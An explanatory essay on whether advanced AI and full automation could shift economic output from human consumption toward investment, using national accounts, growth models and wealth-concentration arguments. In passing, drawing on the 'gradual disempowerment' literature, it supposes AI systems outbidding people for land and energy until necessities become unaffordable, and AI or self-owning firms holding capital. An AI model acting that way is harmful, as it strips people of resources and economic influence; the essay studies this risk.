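# Whether advanced AI could redirect economic production away from human consumption

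## What production is for, and what it would mean to displace consumption

Economic production turns labour, machinery, land, energy and materials into goods and services. In today's market economies, households buy most of the finished output, and most can afford to because someone in them works for pay. Advanced AI, meaning software and robots that could do most or all of the work people now do, would weaken that arrangement because firms could keep producing without paying many workers. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would follow. Output might still reach people through some route other than wages, or it might go into building more machines or into fortunes that their owners never spend.

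Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production," and thought this so obvious that it would be absurd to try to prove it. Smith was attacking the trade policy of the day, which protected manufacturers at the expense of their customers. He was therefore stating what production ought to serve, and complaining that in practice it often served something else.

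### How the national accounts divide output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians sort it by use:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + (exports − imports)

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, defines consumption in *Consumer Spending* as the goods and services that US residents buy or that others buy "on behalf of" them. This includes health care that an employer or a public programme pays for. In *Charting the Economy* (2026), the Bureau defines investment as private spending on lasting capital, such as factories, equipment, software and new houses, plus any change in stocks of unsold goods. Buying shares does not count, because it only transfers a claim on existing capital. Government spending covers both running schools, courts and armies and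 building roads and ports.

Imports are subtracted from the total because the other categories already include them. If an American company installs $1 million worth of foreign-made servers, investment and imports each rise by $1 million, and GDP does not change.

Much trade is between firms, and GDP leaves out the sale of anything the buyer uses up in making something else. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $20, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $50, and the baker sells the bread to households for $100. The sales total $170, but GDP counts only the $100 of bread, because its price already includes the price of the flour and the wheat. The baker's oven lasts for years, so GDP counts its purchase as investment.

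The same rule would hold in an economy full of robots. Electricity that a robot uses to assemble another robot would count only as part of the finished robot's price, and the finished robot would count as investment. A machine-only economy, in which machines produce the output and use it up without needing human workers or consumers, would therefore still have a GDP. That GDP could be very large, but nearly all of it would be investment, so GDP growth alone is not evidence that people are getting anything.

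### How pay and prices tie output to what people want

Households get most of their money from work, property and the state. When US personal income rose by $224.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis listed pay, transfers (mainly Social Security) and income on assets (led by dividends) as the main contributors. Households saved 3.9% of their after-tax income that quarter, so most of the money went back to firms as spending.

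Prices then direct what firms make. If people want more bicycles and fewer cars, bicycle makers earn more, hire more workers and order more machine tools. The toolmaker's orders therefore depend on people who want bicycles and have the money to buy them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls the modern economy "primarily a system of humans producing goods and services for other humans". But firms respond to what people spend, regardless of need. A buyer with ten times the income has ten times the influence on what firms produce, and a person who lost their wages and received nothing in their place would have almost none.

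Americans were consuming at an annual rate of $22.25 trillion in July 2026, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCE)* in the St Louis Fed's FRED database. Household consumption was 68.2% of total output in September 2025, above its long-run average of 64.4%, according to official figures that YCharts compiled in *US Personal Consumption Expenditures*.

The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. For American businesses outside farming, the labour share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Across the whole economy, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of income in the same quarter, according to Commerce Department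 figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. These measures differ in coverage and in how they treat the self-employed, so neither is exactly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite as stable for over a century.

The labour share is at a record low, while the latest figure for the consumption share is above its average. Kulveit and colleagues expect a falling labour share to reduce household purchasing power unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. That may prove right, but it also depends on who receives the profits and whether they spend them. If the owners are people who spend their profits, total consumption can hold up while wages shrink, and the immediate change is in who consumes.

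Much of the theory concerns full automation, in which machines can produce everything, including more machines, without human labour. The labour share could approach zero even without full automation. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. This caps total wages, while output keeps growing with computing power. If total pay stayed at a cap of 50 while the economy grew from 100 to 2,000, the labour share would fall from 50% to 2.5%.

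### Four claims that often run together

"AI will displace human consumption" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

Displacing consumption can mean that its share of output falls. Anyone can check this against the national accounts, but a fall doesn't by itself imply anything about how well people live. One harmless cause would be satiation, the point at which more of a good gives its buyer little or no further benefit. People who already had all the food, space and travel they wanted might leave the rest of output to other uses and not miss it.

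Displacing consumption can mean that it falls in absolute terms, with people eating less, living in smaller homes or going without medicine, even if total output is booming. Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a step-by-step loss of human influence without any sudden seizure of power. They draw a related distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of economic influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

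A different claim is that human aims stop guiding investment. National accounts are little help in testing this, because they record a data centre that will serve hospital patients and one that an automated firm builds only to expand as the same thing, investment, at the same price. A low consumption share doesn't establish the claim either, since a person may want to build a cathedral or a fleet of space telescopes, or to have the largest fortune in the world, and the accounts don't count any of these as consumption.

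The last claim is that machines may take the land, energy and raw materials that people need. Firms can build more robots far faster than anyone can add farmland, so food and power could become more expensive even as output booms. Kulveit and colleagues describe one route to absolute disempowerment in which AI systems outbid people for resources until necessities become unaffordable. A milder version requires no change in what production is for, because data centres that answer people's questions still compete with those people's homes for electricity.

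### Why a share can fall while consumption rises

Suppose output is 100 and households consume 70% of it. Automation then raises output to 2,000 while the consumption share drops to 10%. Consumption still nearly triples, from 70 to 200. The table shows some other cases, all in constant prices.

| Case | Output | Consumption share | Consumption | All other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
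| After automation | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 1,800 |
| After automation, at the old share | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 | 600 |
| After automation, at the break-even share | 2,000 | 3.5% | 70 | 1,930 |
| Early in the change | 120 | 50% | 60 | 60 |

If output grows twentyfold, total consumption falls below its starting level only if consumption's share of output shrinks more than twentyfold, from 70% to below 3.5%. Anyone who predicts that total consumption will fall in a fast-growing economy must therefore expect either that its share will become extremely small or that growth will fail.

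That makes an absolute fall in consumption harder to reach than it first sounds, but the example leaves some things out. Households consuming 200 are better off than before, but they would have had 1,400 at the old share. Whether the missing 1,200 matters depends on how close they are to satiation. If the share falls quickly before output has grown much, as in the last row, consumption dips to 60 before rising to 200, and the dip could last for years. The total also doesn't show how consumption is distributed. If a small group of owners consumed 180 of the 200, everybody else would have 20 between them. And a figure in constant prices averages over all goods, so it could rise while people had many times more entertainment but less living space.

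In the United States, consumption's share of output has sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the amount consumed. According to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, household consumption rose from 74% of output in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932. Households were buying less by then, but their share rose because investment had collapsed. By 1942, as factories turned to war production, the share had fallen below 54%, but Americans were consuming a good deal more than at the bottom of the Depression.

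### When investment is delayed consumption, and when it is a rival

In any one year, an economy at full capacity can put more steel and labour into robot factories only by putting less into other uses, such as kitchens. This trade-off is weaker when workers and plant are idle, and in a growing economy both uses can expand together. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) recorded increases in both investment and consumer spending in a quarter when output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%.

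Over longer periods, economists usually treat investment as deferred consumption. A farmer sows grain instead of eating it to get a bigger harvest. New houses are the clearest case, since people will live in them. On this view, a low consumption share today is a sign of a high level of consumption later.

That reasoning is harder to apply to machines that build machines. Suppose there are 100 machines that never wear out, and each can make either one more machine or one unit of consumer goods a year. If half the stock makes consumer goods from the start, the stock grows by half each year, and after ten years people receive about 2,900 units a year. If all the machines make more machines for ten years and half the stock then switches to consumer goods, people receive 51,200 units a year. Waiting gives people far more in the end, provided that they have something to live on in the meantime.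 But the same argument for waiting applies again in the tenth year, because one more year would double the stock again.

A patient saver eventually stops saving and spends more on consumption, out of impatience, because of old age, or because the children need a house. An accumulator, meaning an owner, human or not, who always prefers more capital to more consumption however rich it becomes, never stops, so its investment takes resources from consumption permanently. For the first ten years, though, the two behave identically, and an observer with perfect national accounts could not tell them apart. The AI investment boom of 2025 and 2026 could be either patient saving or accumulation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market*, reports that US spending on AI equipment rose 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026 while investment in housing fell 3.3%.

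### The main views

Many economists expect production to keep serving human consumption, because people will own the machines, directly or through the state, and will want something from them. Others think that owners who prefer wealth to goods will decide what production is for, since those who save most end up with most of the capital. Kulveit and colleagues, among others, expect most output to go to machines and to firms that no longer depend on people. Much of the disagreement is about whether human wants run out, whether production can keep growing without human buyers, how scarce energy and land will be, and who will own the machines and under what laws.

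## The view that production will go on serving human consumption

The argument that production will keep serving people starts from the idea that investment is deferred consumption. On this view, a machine that never contributes to anything a person wants is worth nothing to its owner. Robots could do all the work, and investment could take most of output, while production still served human consumption.

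### Why people who want consumption would choose an investment boom

Economists usually set this out with the Ramsey model, which takes its name from the mathematician Frank Ramsey. A household owns the economy's capital and decides each year how much output to consume and how much to add to the capital stock. It wants as much enjoyment from consumption as it can get over its whole future, and counts later enjoyment for slightly less than present enjoyment. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the model to study full automation. The household's best plan follows one rule:

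growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) ÷ η

The return is what capital earns in a year after wear and tear. Impatience is the yearly rate at which the household marks down future enjoyment. Eta (η) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as the household consumes more. Doubling a household's consumption halves the value it places on one more unit if η is 1, and cuts that value to a quarter if η is 2.

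A high return on investment is a reason to postpone consumption. A unit of consumption forgone today becomes 1.6 units in ten years at a 5% annual return, and about 13.8 units at 30%. A household that cared only about consumption would therefore build many machines if they were very productive.

How far it would go depends heavily on η. Korinek and Suh show that under full automation, consumption, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, and the household saves a fixed fraction of output. The table applies their formulas to an illustrative case in which machines earn 30% a year after losing 5% of their value to wear, and impatience is 3%.

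| η | Yearly growth of consumption | Share of output consumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 9% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 47% |
| 3 | 9% | 60% |

So a household that wants only consumption might still consume just 9% of output. If output was 100 and consumption 70 when the machines arrived, a household with an η of 1 would cut its consumption to about 9 and take roughly eight years to return to 70. With an η of 2, it would cut to 47 and recover in about three years. Most real households could not survive the first cut, and no real economy could switch immediately from making consumer goods to making robots, but the calculation shows that a steep fall in consumption early in an AI boom could be voluntary.

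When machines can double their number every year, the argument for waiting one more year seems to apply every year. The Ramsey household escapes this trap because each delay gives more goods to a future self who is already rich, and who values them less. Economists add a requirement called the transversality condition, which Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, write as

e^(−ρt) × wealth ÷ consumption^η → 0 as time t goes on,

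where ρ is impatience. In words, the wealth that the household still holds in the very distant future, weighted by how much it would enjoy spending it and marked down for the wait, must shrink towards nothing. A household that saved forever and never consumed would break this condition, since it could make itself better off by spending something. Nothing in physics or in the working of markets enforces the condition. It follows from the assumption that the household wants wealth only for what wealth can buy. Farboodi and colleagues also waive it when growth is so fast that total enjoyment is infinite, because the usual test for the best plan then fails.

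The 30% return may also overstate what a household gains by saving, because the household cares about its return in things it wants to consume, which could be far lower than the rate at which machines multiply. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that one robot might become a hundred within a year while the price of robots collapsed. If the price fell by 99%, the hundred robots would buy only as much consumption as the original one, and the saver would have gained nothing by waiting.

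This is also why many economists expect capital accumulation to limit itself. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Economic Forces, the economist Brian Albrecht puts the return that savers require at perhaps 3–5% a year after depreciation. The trillionth chip may compute as well as the first, but if consumers will pay little for what it adds, its return falls below that threshold and its owner would rather spend than build another. Fast progress also makes old machines obsolete sooner, so investors have to recover more of their money each year. Albrecht grants that returns might stay above the threshold forever, but considers that an extreme case.

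### When an economy has too much capital

Economists can use the golden rule of saving, which Edmund Phelps formulated in 1961, to judge whether investment has gone past the point where it serves consumption. The rule identifies the saving rate that gives people the highest sustainable consumption. Capital is at the golden-rule level when its return, after depreciation, equals the growth rate of the economy. Suppose the economy grows by 3% a year and capital returns only 2%. Every $100 of capital then yields $2 a year but requires $3 of new investment to grow as fast as the economy. Everyone would gain from saving less, because people could consume the $100 now and have $1 more to spend every year afterwards.

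It is hard to know which return to use, because shares, bonds and factories earn different amounts. Andrew Abel, Gregory Mankiw, Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser avoided this problem in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (1989) by comparing total profits with total investment. If owners always take more out of the capital stock than they put in, the economy does not have too much capital. They found that the United States met this condition in every year from 1929, and that six other large economies met it too.

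François Geerolf later disputed this in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*. The profit figures in the earlier work included rent on land, which isn't produced by investment, and some of what the self-employed earn by working. With better figures for both, Geerolf found that no advanced economy clearly passed the test, and that Japan and South Korea had definitely accumulated too much capital. The test can be inconclusive, so this doesn't prove that the other countries had too much. But the result for Japan and South Korea counts against the view that human ownership keeps investment in proportion, because the savers in both economies were human and still built up more capital than consumption could justify. One reason is that people save for retirement even when capital is already plentiful, unlike the single, immortal household in the Ramsey model.

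Full automation would make the test almost useless. With no wages, and leaving land aside, all output would be profit. Profits minus investment would then equal consumption, so an economy that invested 99% of its output and consumed 1% would pass.

The golden rule would also permit far more investment than it does now. In a common textbook case, the saving rate that maximises long-run consumption equals capital's share of income. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, gives an example in which land earns 5% of income and automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. That saving rate would then also rise from about a third to 95%, leaving 5% of a vastly larger output for people to consume.

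### What growth models of AI imply for consumption

Recent growth models apply this reasoning to an economy that AI gradually automates, and consumption rises enormously in these models. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, links spending on computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, computing hardware, AI research and ordinary capital to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time.

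Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best choice for 2025 would have been to invest $25 trillion in AI, or about 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and machines able to do all that work would add enough to later consumption to justify spending this much to get them sooner. When Potlogea and Ho allowed for investors' uncertainty, and for firms that capture only part of the value of their research, the figure was still about 15%. According to Epoch AI, some of the money comes out of other investment at first, so consumption doesn't have to fall by the full amount.

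These numbers are not forecasts. The model's standard settings give a growth rate of 23% for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They also cannot fully explain why actual investment was so far below the level the model's planner chooses. Epoch AI recommends the model for the broad pattern, in which very large investment comes first and accelerating growth follows.

Trammell and Korinek find a similar pattern with a simpler model. If machines can build machines, and the number that each can build in a year keeps rising, then the return on capital keeps rising too, and consumption grows at an ever faster rate. Savers might respond to higher returns by saving a smaller fraction of their income, but not by enough to stop the acceleration, unless η climbs without limit as people get richer, which would amount to severe satiation. They also note that saving could increase, because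 people who live on income from capital currently save a larger fraction of it than people who live on wages, and automation moves income from wage earners to capital owners.

The most extreme result comes from a model by Farboodi and colleagues, in which AI learns each task from data that the economy produces. Either data or machines alone would give only limited growth, because data has diminishing returns, though it never wears out, and machines wear out, though they can multiply. When the two are combined, more of each leads to more of the other, and both output and consumption become infinite by a finite date. No actual economy can do this, so the sensible reading is that growth would keep accelerating until it reached some limit that the model leaves out.

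In the same model, wages stagnate. In Korinek and Suh's model, they collapse once automation is complete, because a worker then earns no more than a machine that does the same job. Consumption soars in both models only because the household that earns the wages also owns the machines. This "representative" household stands in for everybody, so the models leave out how income is divided among people. Someone who owned nothing and lived on wages alone would see little or none of the growth.

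The planner and the households in these models pursue consumption because economists wrote that goal into the equations, so the results are not evidence that production will go on serving people. The models do show that an economy with this goal could put a very large share of output into machines for years, so a large AI investment boom is poor evidence that the goal has changed.

### Goods that only people can provide

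Most of these models treat consumption as a single good that machines can make. But people value some goods and services partly because a person provides them. Economists call these human-intrinsic goods, and examples include live music, sport and personal care. Imas calls a wider group of jobs the "relational sector". A doctor's job belongs in this sector if patients will pay more for a human to deliver the news and comfort them, even if software handles the insurance forms, the records and the diagnosis.

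If owners of machines want such goods, they have to pay people for them. Their wealth would then flow back to other households through ordinary spending, without any need for the state to redistribute it. Trammell shows how strong this effect could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using a formula for a person's well-being:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. In the formula, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of well-being and human services at most 1, and a person can live very well without any human services.

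Even so, the labour share ends up near 100%. In a competitive market, prices follow the value that buyers place on one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. If L stays at 1 because the number of people is fixed, another unit of human service stays worth about 0.37. When K is also 1, another machine-made good is worth ten times as much, and people spend 9% of their budget on human services. As machine output grows, the price of machine-made goods falls so far that human services take 52% of spending when K reaches 5 and 99% when it reaches 10.

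Human services are also a luxury in this example. When there are five units of machine-made goods and one unit of human services per person, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human services, while the very rich spend about five-sixths of their budgets on them. The people who own the most machines would be the biggest employers of musicians, nurses and tutors.

There is little evidence on whether people have such preferences. In an experiment that Imas described to Patel, participants stated how much they would pay for an art print, under rules that gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. They learned that either a person or AI had made the print, and that there was either one copy or 500. People offered much more for the single print by a human artist than for the single print by AI. With 500 copies, offers for the human-made print dropped a lot, while offers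 for the AI-made print didn't change. Imas's explanation is that a unique print connects its owner with the artist, and that buyers already regard anything made by AI as a commodity. Imas didn't tell Patel the size of these differences.

Imas ran the study with Graelin Mandel, according to JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*. In earlier work by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same good once they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not buy it. In *What Will Be Scarce?*, Imas argues that wants of this kind never run out, because they depend on having what other people lack.

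Other experiments are less encouraging. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story and told them either a person or an AI had written it. Readers rated the story lower when they thought an AI had written it, but they were willing to pay just as much to finish it and spent just as long reading. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Researchers at Columbia Business School found that a "human-made" label raised the value people placed on art only when they saw the art next to work labeled "AI-made".

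Art and fiction are also unrepresentative of the economy as a whole. None of the experiments tested care, teaching or medicine, where most of the jobs would have to be. The drop in price at 500 copies suggests that much of the premium was for rarity, which may favor nursing, since an hour of a nurse's attention can't be copied. A premium on one print is weak evidence about how people would divide their whole budget when machines offered things that nobody can buy today.

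### Trammell's reply

Trammell doesn't expect human-intrinsic goods to keep the labour share high. The formula assumes a fixed list of machine-made goods, but history suggests that the list will grow. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 reasoning that people will eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want, and will spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive a negligible share, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States today, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

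The formula can be changed to allow for this. Trammell replaces the fixed ceiling of 10 with a number N that rises as people or machines invent new goods:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

If N grows as fast as K, people never tire of machine-made goods, and another unit is always worth about 0.37, the same as another unit of human service. The human share of spending is then 9% at a K of 10 and 1% at a K of 100. Whether the labour share goes to 100% or to zero therefore depends on how fast machines multiply relative to the invention of new things for them to make. Trammell cites work by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budget on labour-intensive goods, but that the labour share has recently fallen anyway as firms found new uses for capital.

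Time is a further obstacle, because people who attend a human performance give up whatever else they could have done with that time. If machines offered far better ways to spend an evening, people might turn down even free human performances, just as most people would turn down a free ticket to a dull film. Appetite, stamina and space in the house impose similar limits. For example, a meal cooked by a person takes the place of one cooked by a robot.

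Human labour would also have to compete for spending with other scarce things, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets. Armies, lawyers and advertisers spend to have more than their rivals, so their demand for machines may never decline.

Trammell's argument about the labour share is persuasive, although he told Patel that the share could go either way, and Imas stressed in the same conversation that economists lack the data on consumer demand needed to predict it. The argument is a much weaker objection to the idea that production will go on serving consumption. If people keep finding new machine-made goods to want, there is a reason to keep making them for people. People with only their labour to sell would receive a shrinking share of the output, though Trammell takes no stand on whether their wages would rise or fall in absolute terms.

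Trammell expects research to absorb a growing share of capital, possibly approaching all of it, if new goods become steadily harder to invent. National accounts record research as investment, so consumption could shrink towards zero as a share of output even if all the research was aimed at creating new goods for people to enjoy.

### The assumptions that carry the view

This view depends on people owning the machines. The Ramsey equations don't require the household to be human. If an AI system or a self-owning firm held the capital, the equations would apply equally well, and "consumption" would mean whatever that owner wanted to use up. The equations also don't require ownership to be widespread, so production could go on serving human consumption while supplying only a few thousand people.

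Those owners must also be able to enforce their claims. In the models, a household can turn its wealth into goods whenever it likes. In practice, someone who forgoes consumption today for 13.8 times as much in ten years relies on courts, governments and the machines themselves to honour the claim when it falls due. Doubt about this would reduce saving immediately, and the people who trusted the system least would build up the least capital. A 10% chance each year of losing everything has the same effect on saving as ten extra percentage points of impatience. It would raise the share of output that the household consumes from 47% to 61% in the earlier example with an η of 2.

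Finally, the view assumes that people want wealth only for the goods it buys. The household in the Ramsey model gets no pleasure from being rich, from being richer than its neighbours, or from the power that wealth brings. If it did, the transversality condition would no longer guarantee that it ever planned to spend its wealth.

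## The view that owners who prefer wealth to goods will set the aim

Someone who enjoys being rich, or being richer than a rival, has a reason to keep saving after running out of things to buy. Such people exist today, but their factories and offices need workers, so much of what they invest reaches other households as wages, which would not happen under full automation. Trammell and Patel argue in their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, that almost everything would then end up with whichever of the richest people save the most. In June 2026 the two discussed a further step with Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago: if the biggest savers want more capital and have little interest in more goods, their wants will determine most of what the economy makes.

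Trammell and Patel don't take that step in their essay, which is about inequality. At one point they assume that "every dollar invested will eventually be consumed". That assumption is false for accumulators, because some of what they invest is never consumed.

### How saving could decide who owns the machines

At present, accumulating capital tends to lower its return. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer is worth less than the first two. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless interrupted by something like a war or a spendthrift heir. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because rich people who accumulated capital drove down their own returns and raised everyone else's wages. But they expect it to hold in the future, because robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, and accumulating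 capital would no longer lower its return.

Ownership would be very unequal from the start. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, according to Trammell and Patel, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the poorer half, about half of wealth is in property, usually a home, which can't be used to make robots.

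If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, this inequality would settle at a high level. Without wages to reduce it, any lasting difference in saving rates would widen it every year. So would a difference in returns, and rich investors can already buy into young private companies that small investors can't. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

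Saving a lot isn't enough if the saver takes too much risk. Suppose an investment either doubles the money put into it or loses 60%, with equal chances. The average gain is 20%, but someone who stakes everything each time loses a fifth of their fortune over one win and one loss. Someone who stakes a third each time grows richer by about 3% a round. The Kelly rule is the formula that gives this fraction. Trammell and Patel expect the long-run winners to be rich, patient people who invest roughly as the rule recommends and who can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

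### A saver who starts with 1% of the wealth

Suppose machines do all the work and every owner earns 20% a year on their wealth. One owner starts with 1% of all wealth and saves 90% of income, while the others save 30%. That owner's wealth grows by 18% a year and the others' by 6%. The table sets output at 100 in the first year.

| Year | Saver's share of wealth | Output | Consumption share | Saver's consumption | Everyone else's consumption |
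|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 69% | 0.1 | 69 |
| 20 | 8% | 345 | 65% | 3 | 222 |
| 43 | 50% | 2,446 | 40% | 123 | 849 |
| 60 | 86% | 23,821 | 18% | 2,055 | 2,286 |
| 80 | 98% | 573,544 | 11% | 56,307 | 7,332 |

Almost nothing seems to change for the first twenty years, but after about 43 years the saver owns half of everything. The consumption share heads towards 10%, the fraction of income that the saver consumes. Everyone else keeps the same habits, and their consumption grows by 6% a year, reaching about a hundred times its starting level by year 80. They would still lose out on anything in fixed supply that the saver also wanted. In the terms used earlier, this is relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment.

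The example also shows how much the argument depends on the rate of return. If the saver earned 5% a year instead of 20%, it would take about 158 years to own half. Like the economist Brian Albrecht, Imas argued to Patel that the rich would spend more and invest less if returns fell. Patel replied with the case of a greedy industrialist who keeps wanting more robots, and Trammell agreed that this one buyer could sustain the value of robots.

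Lower returns could also lead other owners to sell. Under the Ramsey rule, a household runs down its wealth once the return drops below its rate of impatience. If that rate were 3% for ordinary owners and the return fell to 2%, they would start selling while an accumulator kept buying. In *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*, Luo, Nie and Zou (2021) found that when people in their model want wealth for its own sake, the real interest rate is lower and consumption is more unequal. A fall in returns would therefore slow an accumulator but might not stop it from taking over.

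How owners measure their wealth also matters. In Trammell's example, robots multiply while their price collapses, so an owner who wants the most robots makes great progress, while one who wants the largest fortune measured in money may make none.

### Patience concentrates wealth, but does not by itself displace consumption

The idea that the most patient people end up with everything is almost a century old. Frank Ramsey ended the 1928 paper behind the Ramsey model by guessing that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that cannot borrow.

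Suppose one household has an impatience of 2% and another of 3%, and the return on capital falls as capital builds up. When the return reaches 3%, the second household stops saving. The first keeps saving, which pushes the return below 3%, and the second begins to sell its capital. The economy settles when the return reaches 2%. At that point the first household owns all the capital and the second lives on its wages. A much smaller difference in patience would lead to the same result.

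Becker's proof covered only the resting point. Mitra and Sorger's *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013) showed that the economy always reaches it, and that the most patient household owns everything after a finite time. Their proof treats time as continuous, and in versions where time moves in separate steps, such as years, ownership can cycle or even become chaotic. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* also found that less patient people may keep some capital if newcomers without wealth keep joining the economy.

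In these models, the losers still have wages to live on. Full automation is closer to a case Hayashi describes, in which the return never falls. Wealth and consumption then grow without limit for households whose impatience is below the return, and shrink towards zero for the rest. At a 20% return, nearly everyone's wealth and consumption would grow, though at different speeds, while at 2% many people's would shrink.

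At Becker's steady state, the winning household, which owns everything, replaces its worn-out machines and consumes the rest of its income, so it stops accumulating wealth. Production still serves consumption, even though a single household does most of the consuming. Production would shift away from consumption only if the owner wanted wealth for its own sake.

### Models in which wealth is worth having for its own sake

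In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) argued that many rich people want wealth itself, because the usual reasons for saving don't explain their behavior. People who save for their own old age should eventually spend the money. But in four American surveys between 1983 and 1995, the wealth of the richest 1% did not fall noticeably after age 65. This group also held far more wealth relative to their income than simulated savers who valued the future as highly as the present.

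A wish to provide for children doesn't explain rich people's saving well either. Only 2% of the richest households in the 1992 survey named leaving an inheritance as their main reason to save. Among rich elderly people with children, 23% had spent more than their income in the past year, while essentially none of those without children had. The sample included very few childless people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

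Carroll's alternative is a model in which people get satisfaction both from what they consume and from the wealth they keep. In the simplest version, a person with lifetime wealth W chooses consumption c so that

c² + c = W + 1

and keeps the rest. With a W of 1, the person consumes everything. With 5 they consume 2 and keep 60%, with 109 they consume 10 and keep 91%, and with 9,899 they consume 99 and keep 99%. Consumption never stops rising, but it becomes a vanishing fraction of wealth.

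Everyone in this model has the same preferences, and no one needs to be unusually greedy. The model only requires that the appeal of owning more fades more slowly than the appeal of consuming more. This makes it more worrying than the story in which only a few unusual people accumulate wealth. If Carroll is right about how people would behave with vast fortunes, an automated economy that made ordinary owners a thousand times richer would turn them into accumulators too.

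The model covers greed, power, status, pride in one's work and plans for philanthropy, motives that Carroll considers impossible to distinguish by how people save. They have very different implications for what production is for. Someone saving to endow hospitals will eventually buy things for people, unlike someone who wants wealth only as a measure of success. But philanthropy doesn't guarantee consumption by existing people. In the essay for Forethought, Trammell describes a donor who could turn each unit of capital into one happy artificial mind, and who values the millionth as much as the first, so would always want more capital. Production would still serve a human aim, but few other humans would get anything from it.

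### Why two rivals could be enough

Competition can have the same effect as an insatiable appetite. In the essay for Forethought, Trammell argues that once capital can be made without labour, two people competing over the size of their capital stocks could in principle drive the capital share of income to 100%.

Suppose each owner cares about their share of the two owners' combined capital. If each owns an amount w, one more machine is worth 1/(4w) to its owner. When both double their stocks, the value of one more machine halves, but each has twice as many machines, so capital as a whole matters to them as much as before. By contrast, in the earlier formula, where people tire of a fixed list of machine-made goods, doubling the quantity from 5 to 10 cuts the value of one more unit by a factor of about 150. A rich person soon has enough cars, but rival owners keep wanting more capital because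 each one's purchases reduce the other's share.

Two owners are enough for a race. They don't need to persuade anyone else to join or own most of the capital at the beginning, because people who compete by investing grow richer than people who compete by buying yachts. If only first place counted, the incentive might not weaken as the stocks grew. Trammell points to milder forms that already exist, in which rich people buy sports teams, racehorses and newspapers that bring prestige but earn less than other investments would.

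In an economy that still needed workers, owners competing to build up wealth would have to hire people to build their factories, and those people would spend their wages on food and rent. After full automation, machines would both place and fill the orders for new factories, so the competition would no longer create wages.

The argument depends on both rivals preferring to compete through capital. If one switched to building the best public parks, the other might have to follow, and people would get more parks.

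### How the rich save now

Patel pointed out to Imas and Trammell that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend the money on consumption. Zuckerberg prefers instead to let the wealth compound and have the company build data centres. Whether rich people generally behave like this depends on what counts as saving.

The best data are from Norway, where the tax authorities record both income and wealth. In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2025) used 33.4 million yearly observations from 2006 to 2015. They found that the typical saving rate was about 7% of income at almost every level of wealth above the poorest quarter. When they counted gains in asset prices as both saving and income, the rate rose with wealth and reached about 50% for the richest 1%. It rose because the rich owned more houses and shares and didn't sell them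 when prices went up.

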